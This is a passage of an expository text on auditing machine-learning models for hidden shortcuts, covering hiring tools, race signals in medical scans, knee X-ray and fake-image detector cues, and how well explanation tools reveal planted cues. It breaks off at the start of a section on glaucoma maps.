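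Deleting the signal and testing a model on what remains is most informative when the signal has a definite location. An auditor can delete the speech from voice recordings and test on the silence, and researchers have done the same with chest X-rays by covering the lungs. Good performance on the silence shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model trained on whole recordings uses it. Poor performance doesn't rule out shortcuts in the collection either. If the patients were older than the healthy volunteers, a model could use the age of their voices, and deleting the speech would remove that cue too. Matching the two groups on age would catch this.

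### Changing something that should not matter

Matching and removal usually require the training data, which companies rarely share. A third kind of audit requires only permission to submit inputs, or a paid account. The auditor chooses a feature that should not affect the judgment, makes pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, and compares the scores.

Auditors should start by submitting the same input more than once. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes such a test of two recruitment products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The campaign group created ten identical applicants and ten identical job advertisements. For a legal post, Talenteria's scores for the same CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. With a pass mark of 6, chance would have decided whether this applicant reached an interview. Manatal was more consistent for a technology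 post, giving eight of ten copies of a CV a score of 28 percent.

Privacy International also gave identical scripted answers in 16 of Talenteria's video interviews. Scores for the legal post ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. This spread is harder to interpret than the CV spread, because the automated interviewer sometimes repeated a question or failed to ask the next one. But if scores vary by a point when the applicant changes nothing, a one-point difference after changing the applicant's glasses or background is no evidence that the change mattered.

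Talenteria replied that it had since updated its models and scoring, so some of the results might not apply to the current product. It also said that recruiters could now replace the score with their own and that employers should not rely on the product alone. Manatal did not reply.

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) carried out a more systematic audit in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*. They examined Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate applicants' personalities from CVs and LinkedIn profiles. Both systems score applicants on dominance, influence, steadiness and a fourth trait, which Crystal calls conscientiousness. The researchers bought subscriptions and submitted material from 94 graduate students at New York University.

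They identified changes that the companies treated as unimportant, such as saving a CV in another format. They then applied a standard from psychological testing. For decisions about individuals, scores from two versions of a test should correlate at 0.90 at least, and preferably 0.95.

| Change | Product | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
|---|---|---|
| PDF instead of plain text | Crystal | 0.82 to 0.92 |
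| PDF instead of Word | Humantic AI | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the CV | Humantic AI | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of CV | Crystal | 0.23 to 0.53 |

The ranges cover the different personality traits. Crystal fell below the minimum for dominance and influence when only the file format changed. Submitting a PDF instead of plain text roughly doubled two people's steadiness scores and roughly halved two others'.

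Rhea and colleagues found out why a LinkedIn address affected Humantic AI's personality scores. When a document contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, the software linked the two and took information from the LinkedIn profile. Afterwards, a page containing only that email address received the same personality score. In one case, the software linked a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of a reference the participant had listed. The tests with and without the LinkedIn address were about four months apart, so changes to the software or the profiles may explain part of the difference in scores.

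A CV and a LinkedIn profile can contain different information, so replacing one with the other is not as clearly irrelevant as changing the file format. But both companies let employers rank applicants against each other even when the scores come from different sources, and such a ranking is valid only if the source does not affect the scores.

Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to cooperate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, and so gave up a chance to see the data and the model.

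#### Glasses, bookshelves and German

Journalists have applied the same approach to video interviews. In 2021, the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested Retorio, a product from Munich that estimates personality from video. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that an actress scored lower on conscientiousness when she wore glasses, and much lower on neuroticism when she wore a headscarf. Another person scored much higher on conscientiousness with a bookshelf or a picture in the background. A Black woman scored lower on agreeableness and higher on neuroticism when the journalists darkened her video. Changing the sound had little effect, although the company said the software used it.

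An actress cannot give exactly the same performance twice, so some of the difference between her videos may have come from her face or voice. Darkening an existing recording avoids this problem, and generative models can now make subtler edits.

Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* reports that one of Retorio's founders added that the product assists recruiters and does not filter applicants automatically. The first reply may well be true, since a bookshelf could also impress human interviewers. If observers supplied the labels, the bookshelf might help to predict them, but an employer would still learn little from it about how somebody will work.

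MIT Technology Review took the reverse approach and changed something that should matter a great deal. Its journalist Hilke Schellmann answered an automated telephone interview from Curious Thing in English and received 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then answered the same questions by reading a German Wikipedia article about psychometrics. The software gave her 6 out of 9 for English competency, and gave the same score when she repeated the test.

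Schellmann also read the German article to software from MyInterview, which rated her a 73 percent match for the job. Its transcript had turned the German into English nonsense, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up." A psychologist working with MyInterview said the software had drawn the personality traits from her voice, not her words. Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology, told the magazine that intonation is not a reliable sign of personality. Curious Thing's co-founder said nobody had tested its system in German before and called the result valuable.

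This test had only one candidate, so we can't use it to judge how well either product ranks people who answer in English. But it does show that both could return a plausible-looking score when there was nothing sensible to score. A recruiter would have noticed the problem immediately on opening the transcript, but not from seeing "73 percent" alone.

A system can pass such tests without measuring what it claims to. Software that gave every applicant the same score, for example, would never react to glasses or file formats. Rhea and colleagues stress that stability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. The auditor must also think of the right thing to change, and is much less likely to think of a cue that no human can perceive than of something visible like glasses.

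### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because the analysis no longer added much once language processing had improved. After the company announced the change in January 2021, its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told a journalist that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power, and about 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*).

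These figures and EPIC's statement that facial expressions had made up 10 to 30 percent of a candidate's score can both be true. If two features carry much the same information, a model may give weight to both, yet lose little accuracy when a developer removes one. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often align closely.

A silence test measures how well a model does without the signal it should be using. HireVue did the reverse when it compared a model with and without facial data to see how much a disputed signal added to the rest. HireVue did its own research, so the figures deserve some caution, but a company that sold facial analysis had little reason to understate its value until it decided to drop it.

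Public criticism also played a part. EPIC (2021) notes that the announcement came a year after EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Kahn that the extra predictive value was not worth the concern it caused. None of these reasons is an admission that the facial features were invalid.

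On the same day, HireVue (2021) reported that an outside audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) had concluded that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The company says the audit and the removal of facial analysis were independent of each other. ORCAA examined one typical assessment for early-career candidates, not all of the company's algorithms. It recommended investigating how the system treats different accents. It also found that minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, which the system had difficulty scoring and often sent to human reviewers.

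### Comparing pass rates between groups

Many audits of hiring tools compare results between groups of applicants instead of looking for the cue, so they can detect unequal treatment even when nobody can perceive what the system is responding to. A common standard in the United States, the four-fifths rule, flags a job if any group's success rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's. For example, if the tool recommends half of the applicants in the most successful group, it should recommend at least 40 percent in every other group.

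In 2026, Stanford researchers applied this test to Pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of games. They flagged a job only if the gap was also statistically significant (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Stanford University (2026) reports that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied to jobs where the tool appeared to be biased. These percentages include everyone who applied to such jobs, whether or not the tool wrongly rejected them. A low pass rate also does not show which feature is responsible, or whether that feature is related to performance at work. Somebody would have to examine the features or follow people into the job to find out.

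The same study shows how one faulty cue could affect a person repeatedly. Pymetrics stores an applicant's scores for up to 330 days and reuses them when the person applies to another employer. Fortune (2026) reports that among applicants to ten jobs that used the tool, 4 percent failed at all ten, more than the researchers would expect if each employer had decided independently.

Comparing groups works only if the test data contain the differences that matter. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) covers an Eightfold product that interviews applicants aloud, transcribes their answers, and has a language model score the transcript. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, and Eightfold's product passed. In Eightfold's data from 1,645 real applicants, 75.4 percent of men and 74.7 percent of women reached the overall median score.

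The company had too few real applicants to compare racial groups, so it used a language model to play applicants. It created 238 artificial interviews for each group and indicated race only through the applicant's name. The lowest group's rate was 96 percent of the highest group's, well above the four-fifths threshold.

This is good evidence that the name alone makes little difference to the score. In real interviews, however, speech recognition might transcribe some accents less accurately, and changing only the name would not reveal that. BABL AI warns that the artificial interviews may differ from real ones. A better test would have people with different accents read the same answers aloud and compare the transcripts and scores.

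## Information present in an image and information used by the model

When a system treats groups of people differently, one possible explanation is that it has detected who belongs to which group and acts on that. For a medical scan, this explanation involves three claims:

1. The scan contains information about the group, so some method can predict the group from the image.
2. The model encodes that information, so somebody can predict the group from the numbers the model computes on its way to a verdict.
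3. The verdict depends on the information, so it would change if the information changed and everything else stayed the same.

A model can use information from an image only if the image contains it and the model encodes it. But a model may not encode everything in an image, or use everything it encodes. Similarly, a border officer may notice a traveller's eye colour in a passport photograph without letting it affect the decision. Researchers often conclude that a model uses information after showing only that the information is present or encoded.

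### Race in medical scans

Doctors know of no sign in an X-ray that reliably reveals a patient's race. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, nevertheless trained neural networks to predict it very accurately. The labels were patients' own descriptions of their race, which the researchers treat as a social category and not a biological one. (The journal version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, appeared in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author.)

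Models identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on three collections, and 0.96 to 0.98 when researchers tested each model on the other two. Chest CT scans gave 0.96 within one collection and 0.87 and 0.90 on two others, and neck X-rays gave 0.92. For hand X-rays and mammograms, the preprint gives two slightly different sets of figures, all between 0.82 and 0.91. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* on removing identifying details from medical images, human radiologists do no better than chance at recognising race from scans, while models can recognise it even from a photograph of a screen displaying the scan.

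Banerjee and colleagues tested several possible explanations for how the model predicts race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and the patient's diagnoses with 0.61 at most. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers capped the brightness of the image to hide differences in bone density. The AUC was still 0.96 on one collection and 0.94 on another. None of these differences explains the result by itself, though the researchers acknowledge that many of them together might.

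They also degraded the chest X-rays in various ways:

| Change to the image | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Shrinking it to 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Blacking out one ninth of it | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Keeping only one ninth of it | 0.60 to 0.88, depending on which part |
| Adding random noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring it | 0.64 to 0.72 |

Models did better than chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels. In another test, the researchers used filters to separate broad shading from fine texture. Models given only the shading did well until the image was obviously blurred, and those given only the texture did well on images that the radiologists could not even recognise as X-rays.

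Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over the whole image and that no reasonable degradation removes it. The filtering and cropping results support this better than the noise and blur results, where the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64. But the researchers added noise and blur only to the test images, so part of that drop may have occurred because the models had never seen such images in training.

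The preprint warns that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same scans could not tell. This is true of a radiologist checking one scan at a time, but a hospital that records race could discover the problem by comparing error rates between racial groups.

### What in the image reveals race

The filtering results suggested to some of the same researchers that the overall mix of light and dark might matter more than anatomy. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*. For each of 298,827 chest X-rays, they counted how many pixels had each of 255 shades of grey, and trained models on the counts alone. Shuffling an X-ray's pixels would not change these counts, so the models had no access to shapes or positions.

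The best model distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.99 for models that Burns and colleagues trained on whole images. Shades near the dark end, which roughly correspond to background, skin, muscle and parts of the lung, were more common in images of Black patients. Some lighter shades, which correspond to bone and some organs, were less common.

Different X-ray settings could produce such differences, so the researchers also tested only male inpatients aged 60 to 80 who were X-rayed on one model of machine with the same voltage and similar exposure. A neural network still separated Black from White patients with an AUC of about 0.69 from the grey-level counts, so the recorded settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Body build might still contribute, because a larger body changes the mix of greys even after the shapes have been removed.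 Burns and colleagues also note that they can't tell whether the earlier networks relied on grey levels. They showed that the counts contain the information, but a network with access to the whole image may use something else.

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects models that predict race. These effects partly reflect biases in the study's two chest X-ray collections. For example, if patients of one race more often arrived by ambulance and had their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, a model could get some information about race by recognising the type of X-ray. Banerjee and colleagues had argued against explanations of this kind, partly because two of their collections came from hospitals that used the same locations and procedures for everyone. But patients in the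 same department can still need different kinds of X-ray.

Earlier research had found that models miss disease more often in some underserved groups. Lotter reduced this bias by adjusting for the technical differences, without using patients' demographic data. Hospitals may therefore be able to correct part of an unfair result without identifying everything in the image that reveals race.

The signal is easier to locate in heart scans. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that models could still predict race accurately from magnetic resonance images with the heart removed, but did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart. Much of the signal seems to come from fat under the skin and from image artefacts. The study also found that models for outlining the heart encode race, and it calls this encoding a likely cause of their unequal performance. That may be right,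 but finding that a model encodes race doesn't show that the encoding affects its outlines.

### Testing whether a disease model uses race

Banerjee and colleagues similarly inferred that disease models are likely to learn cues to race and use them in their decisions. A deep network turns an image into a list of numbers, and its last layer combines those numbers into a verdict. The researchers trained a network to detect disease, froze all but the last layer, and replaced that layer with one trained to predict race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for identifying Black patients.

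Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why this conclusion doesn't follow. In a simplified version of their argument, a network computes only two numbers, u and v, and its last layer calculates

disease score = u + v.

A patient with u = 3 and v = 1 gets a disease score of 4, and so does a patient with u = 1 and v = 3. If u − v is positive for one racial group and negative for the other, a new last layer that computes u − v would identify race perfectly, even though both patients have the same disease score. The two tasks use the same features but combine them differently.

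Glocker and colleagues tried the frozen-network test on four networks to check whether this could happen in practice. One had learned to detect disease from chest X-rays of Asian, Black and White patients, and another only from X-rays of White patients. A third had learned to classify ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection and had never processed a medical image. The fourth had random weights and no training.

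| Network before the new last layer | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black | AUC, White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Random weights | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on photographs can't have learned to detect race in X-rays, yet its features predict race about as well as the disease models' features do. A high score on this test may therefore mean only that the image contains the information and that the network preserves it.

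A low score does not prove that the information is absent either. A simple last layer can miss information that a more complex one would find, although Glocker and colleagues compare their test to a medical test that never misses a case. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed everything about race that a weighted sum could extract from a network's features. A small neural network could still recover race from what remained, with an AUC of 0.91.

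#### Three further checks

Glocker and colleagues used three other methods to look for signs that the model used race. They first drew new test samples in which the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease. In the original data, Black patients were younger and had different rates of disease, which can produce unequal error rates even if a model does not use race.

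This removed some differences but not others. On one collection, the model had given the all-clear to 23 percent of the Black patients who should not have received it and 20 percent of the White patients who should not have. With the new samples, both figures were 20 percent. But a gap remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. At the same threshold, the model found 72 percent of cases in Black patients and 78 percent in White patients.

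They also trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race helped to detect disease, learning both might have improved the diagnoses, but the AUC for disease hardly changed. This network encoded race much more strongly than the ordinary disease model did. In the frozen-network test, the ordinary model's average AUC for race was about 0.17 lower. This suggests that training on disease did not strongly push the ordinary model to represent race.

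Finally, Glocker and colleagues looked for the directions in which the networks' internal numbers varied most. In the ordinary disease model, the main direction separated sick patients from healthy ones and showed no obvious pattern by race. In the network trained on all three tasks, race varied mostly along different directions from disease. Statistical tests found some links between race and the disease scores, including a shift in the pleural effusion score for Black patients. They conclude that they have no strong evidence that the model uses race, but that their methods could have missed a weak effect.

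An overseer can't assume that one chest X-ray model is safe because researchers have cleared another. Glocker's team later examined a chest X-ray foundation model, a general-purpose network that developers adapt to particular tasks. The Radiological Society of North America reports that the model's disease-related features differed significantly by race and sex. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias* reports that performance in detecting pleural effusion dropped by 10.7 to 11.6 percent for Black patients.

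#### Removing race and measuring the loss

Kim and colleagues tried to measure dependence more directly, using six foundation models and chest X-rays from a collection of 60,518 patients. They worked with each network's internal numbers, X, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Estimate how much of X a patient attribute can predict, using a linear regression. Call this X̂.
2. Subtract it, leaving X̃ = X − X̂.
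3. Train a new disease classifier on X̃.
4. Calculate the loss, AUC(X) − AUC(X̃).

| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average loss in AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex and race more strongly than heart failure, but removing information about heart failure reduced accuracy about twelve times as much as removing information about race. This makes sense because heart failure is medically related to several of the findings the classifiers had to predict. Across 24 attributes, how strongly an attribute was linked to a finding in the patient data explained about half the variation in how much accuracy fell.

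These results show that classifiers can perform almost as well without the race information that Kim and colleagues removed. Because the researchers trained new classifiers after removing it, the small loss in performance doesn't rule out that the original ones gave it weight. The same is true of HireVue's facial data. The method also removes only what a linear regression can capture. When Kim and colleagues tried a nonlinear method on five attributes, sex and race again had the smallest effects, though not zero.

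Many people worry that encoded race causes unequal results. MIT News (2024) reports on a study in which the models that predicted demographics best also had the largest accuracy gaps between groups. The researchers suggested that the models may be using demographic shortcuts. But this correlation across models could have other causes, and Kim and colleagues found a different pattern. In their data, AUC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, which is 46 times the average AUC lost by removing race from the models' features. One of the two models that depended most on race had the smallest gap. Kim and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to differences in how common each finding is in each group. If they are right, removing race from a model's features would do little to equalize its results.

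Software for auditing models can also blur the distinction between encoding information and using it. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts. The methods look in a model's internal numbers for information about a patient attribute beyond what the diagnosis explains. By Glocker and colleagues' argument, a network that has only ever processed photographs could fail such a test. Three of the methods also reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree eliminated these false alarms, but methods that all measure encoding can't establish that a model uses the information, even when they agree.

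### Pain, beans and beer in the same knees

Two studies using data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American collection of knee X-rays and patient records, show how hard it can be to tell a discovery from a shortcut.

Black patients with osteoarthritis report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' own pain reports from their X-rays instead of reproducing radiologists' grades. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions for 43 percent. The researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from something in the knee that the standard grades miss, rather than from causes outside the knee, such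 as stress.

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling used the same collection to predict things a knee cannot reveal. Their networks identified patients who avoided refried beans with an AUC of 0.63, and patients who avoided beer with an AUC of 0.73. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that there were over 25,000 X-rays and that the researchers do not think the results are due to chance. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, such models can use differences in X-ray equipment and markings from particular clinics. The team could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Removing these cues helped only slightly, because the networks used others.

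The pain study is clearly more plausible, since knee damage can cause pain and eating beans doesn't leave marks on a knee. But an overseer who relies on plausibility alone would reject any surprising discovery and accept any shortcut that has a plausible explanation. The AUC doesn't settle the question either, because 0.73 would be a respectable result for many medical predictions.

The share of the racial gap in reported pain that a model explains is better evidence, but a shortcut could produce that too. Researchers calculate this share by comparing Black and White patients with the same severity score and measuring how much of the gap remains. A model that only recognised race would not reduce the gap, because Black patients would still report more pain than White patients with the same score, but a model that recognised the clinic might reduce it.

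In a hypothetical example, patients at one clinic report an average pain of 30 and those at another report 20, with no racial difference within either clinic. The first clinic treats 80 Black and 20 White patients, and the second treats 20 Black and 80 White patients. Black patients then average 28 and White patients 22, a gap of 6 points. If a network recognises each clinic's imaging machine and predicts that clinic's average, it accounts for 100 percent of the gap without using anything in the knee, because there is no racial difference among patients with the same predicted pain.

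Banerjee and colleagues mention that an earlier network for assessing osteoarthritis from knee X-rays, apparently this one, could not identify patients' race. That is reassuring about race but says nothing about the clinic. The bean and beer results show that shortcuts are available in this collection, not that the pain model took one. Several tests could help to decide:

| Test | Expected result if the model detects knee damage | Expected result if it recognises the clinic |
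|---|---|---|
| Compare patients from the same clinic, machine and year | It still predicts pain | It does no better than guessing |
| Hide the joint, then train on the rest of the image | It does much worse | It does about as well |
| Test at a clinic that supplied no training data | It still predicts pain | It does no better than guessing |
| Compare two knees of one patient on the same day | The more painful knee usually scores higher | The scores don't follow the pain |

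Comparing one patient's two knees is especially useful because the patient's race, weight, income and diet are the same for both, as is the clinic that takes the X-rays, so none of these can explain why one knee gets a higher score. Beer avoidance is also the same for both knees, so a model that detects it has no difference to predict. However, a patient may stand differently to protect a sore knee, and the model scoring the knees could pick up the posture instead of the damage. Hiding the joint in the image would help to rule that out.

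Matching patients by clinic, machine and year is less decisive, because Hill and colleagues found that blocking one shortcut often led the network to another. Some of those cues may also reflect real facts about the patient. If people who avoid beer differ in age, sex or weight, a knee X-ray could contain information about those traits, and a network could use it to predict who avoids beer even if beer had no effect on the knee.

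### Fake images and file formats

Detectors of AI-generated images can learn a shortcut unrelated to what the picture shows. Photographs in a training set are usually JPEG files, which save space by simplifying fine detail in small blocks of pixels. Generated images often lack this compression and come in a few standard sizes. A detector can then score well by treating traces of JPEG compression as a sign that an image is real.

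Researchers can test whether a detector relies on JPEG compression by saving a generated image as a JPEG, which changes the file but not the scene, and checking whether the detector now calls it real. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used collection, had learned to use differences in compression and size between real and generated images. When the researchers removed these differences from the training data, two standard detectors became more than 11 percentage points better at recognising images from generators they had not encountered in training. With the differences present, the detectors could classify the training images without learning much about the traces that generators leave.

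Real and fake images in the same file format can still differ in content, for example if more of the fakes are portraits. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a generator to make a fake version of each real photograph, so that both show the same scene. It reports that a detector trained on these pairs did better than earlier detectors across images from 27 generators.

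## Whether explanation tools reveal cues that nobody can see

The researchers who tested fake-image detectors for reliance on traces of JPEG compression already suspected that compression mattered. An overseer may not suspect the relevant cue, particularly if people cannot perceive it. Explanation tools, which aim to show what a model relied on, could help if they can identify cues that nobody already suspects.

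An explanation is faithful if it states what the model used, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to the reader. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from the fine noise that one hospital's scanner leaves across every image. A doctor might believe an explanation that cites a shadow in the left lung and doubt one that cites the noise, even though only the second is faithful. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but to judge whether it is faithful they have to test the model, for example by adding the noise to other images and checking whether the score rises.

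### What the tools compute

An attribution map shows how much each part of an image contributed to the output. The simplest kind uses gradients. If S is the model's score for a class and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows

aᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ,

which is how fast the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. SmoothGrad averages such maps over many slightly noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference in brightness.

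Another method, SHAP, covers regions of the image and records how the score changes. In an invented example, the score is 0.1 with regions A and B both covered, 0.5 with only A visible, 0.3 with only B visible and 0.9 with both visible. Uncovering A first adds 0.4 and uncovering it second adds 0.6, so SHAP credits A with the average, 0.5. B gets 0.3 by the same calculation. The two credits add up to 0.8, the total change in the score when both regions are uncovered.

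Attribution works best for a cue with a definite location. The invented model described earlier distinguishes dogs from cats by the average brightness of 10,000 pixels. Every pixel has a gradient of 1/10,000, so the attribution map is a uniform grey. The map is a faithful explanation, but a viewer learns only that every pixel matters equally.

Concept activation vectors test whether a model relies on a concept that the user chooses. The best-known version, TCAV, has four steps:

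1. Collect images that contain the concept, such as stripes, and images that don't.
2. Record the numbers that one layer of the network computes for each image.
3. Find the direction, v, that best separates the two groups of numbers.
4. For images of a class, check whether a small step along v raises the score for that class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it does.

Step 4 measures whether the score responds to the concept, not only whether the network encodes it. The concept doesn't have to appear in a particular part of the image, so TCAV could in principle detect reliance on blur or scanner noise. But somebody has to think of the concept first and supply examples.

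Training-example ranking is meant to find the training images that contributed most to a verdict. Retraining the model without each image in turn would take too long, so influence functions use gradients to estimate how the model's error on a test image would change if one training image had slightly more weight. The user doesn't have to know what the cue is to use this method. If the top-ranked images all came from the same scanner, the user might discover this from hospital records, but without those records would see only ordinary-looking X-rays.

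A sparse autoencoder is a second model that breaks a network's internal numbers into simpler parts. It rewrites the list of numbers h as a sum of directions dⱼ from a large dictionary, each with a strength zⱼ, and training keeps

‖h − Σ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, whose importance λ sets, pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few directions are active for any one input. Nobody has to specify these directions in advance, so one of them might correspond to a cue that people have never noticed. But a person or another AI then has to name each direction by examining the inputs that activate it most, and may find nothing that those inputs visibly share.

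Counterfactual editing means changing the input and measuring how the verdict changes, as in the tests with glasses and bookshelves. Some generative models edit a photograph or scan to follow a written instruction such as "add a lung mass", so someone has to name the cue first. Others don't need a named cue because they search for a realistic image that resembles the original but gets a different verdict. Software can measure the difference between the two images even if nobody can see it, but someone still has to work out what it means.

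### Planted cues

Researchers can test explanation tools by building a model that depends on a cue they choose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added one of three cues (a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty had the tag.

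To confirm that a model depended on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many it then assigned to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if more than 85 percent switched, and clean if fewer than 10 percent switched for each of the three cues.

They first measured how well attribution maps worked for someone who knew what to look for. The ideal map for a spurious model highlights only the cue. The table gives the similarity between this ideal and the plain gradient maps of images containing the tag, where 1 is a perfect match:

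| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also when the model ignored it. For the dogs, the clean model's maps were even closer to the ideal. An overseer who saw such a map could easily reject a sound model. The maps may highlight an ignored tag because some maps reflect the edges in an image more than the model's decision, and a tag has sharp edges. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which maps stayed nearly the same after researchers randomised the model's weights. A map that doesn't depend on what the model learned can't faithfully explain its verdict.

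None of the four attribution methods reliably detected reliance on the blurred background. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, and raised fewer false alarms, but it detected blur poorly even when they supplied blur as a concept. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, the results for spurious and clean models looked alike.

Training-example ranking responded to all three cues, including blur. When a test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the model relied on the cue than if it did not. But to use this method, an overseer has to choose a test image that contains the cue and then recognise what the top-ranked images share.

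#### What users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. The median answers were:

| What participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
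|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the spurious model. Unwarned participants with maps or concept scores rated it one point lower than the clean model, but that still put it in the middle of the scale, which is a weak response to a model that changes its answer whenever somebody adds an irrelevant cue. Participants who saw influential training images gave both models the same median rating, with or without a warning.

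### Information in the explanations that people miss

Explanations may contain evidence that users fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human user with a classifier. For each of three cues, they trained 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not, and produced explanations from all 200. They trained the classifier on the explanations from 140 models, then tested whether it could identify which of the other 60 relied on the cue, where guessing would be right half the time.

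On pictures of simple shapes, its accuracy was:

| Planted cue | Attribution maps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |

The classifier could often detect reliance on the noise from a single explanation, even though the noise has no location. Using only the maps, it was right 85.7 percent of the time for pictures that belonged to the cue's class but contained no noise. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about spurious cues in a form that people can't perceive.

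They also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with artificial explanations, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images score close to zero on their data, so the meaning of a score seems to depend heavily on the kind of image. The user study avoids this problem because it measures people's decisions.

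The reply only partly answers the worry about unknown cues. The classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue and 70 that did not. An overseer who doesn't know the cue can't build such a collection. The experiment shows that the explanations contain useful information, but a classifier that recognises reliance on noise may not help with a cue that nobody has planted before.

### Maps that mislead

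A map can highlight the right place and still mislead the overseer. Doctors look for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. They compare the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, a hollow in the disc. A cup that is large relative to the disc is a warning sign, but a large disc alone is not.

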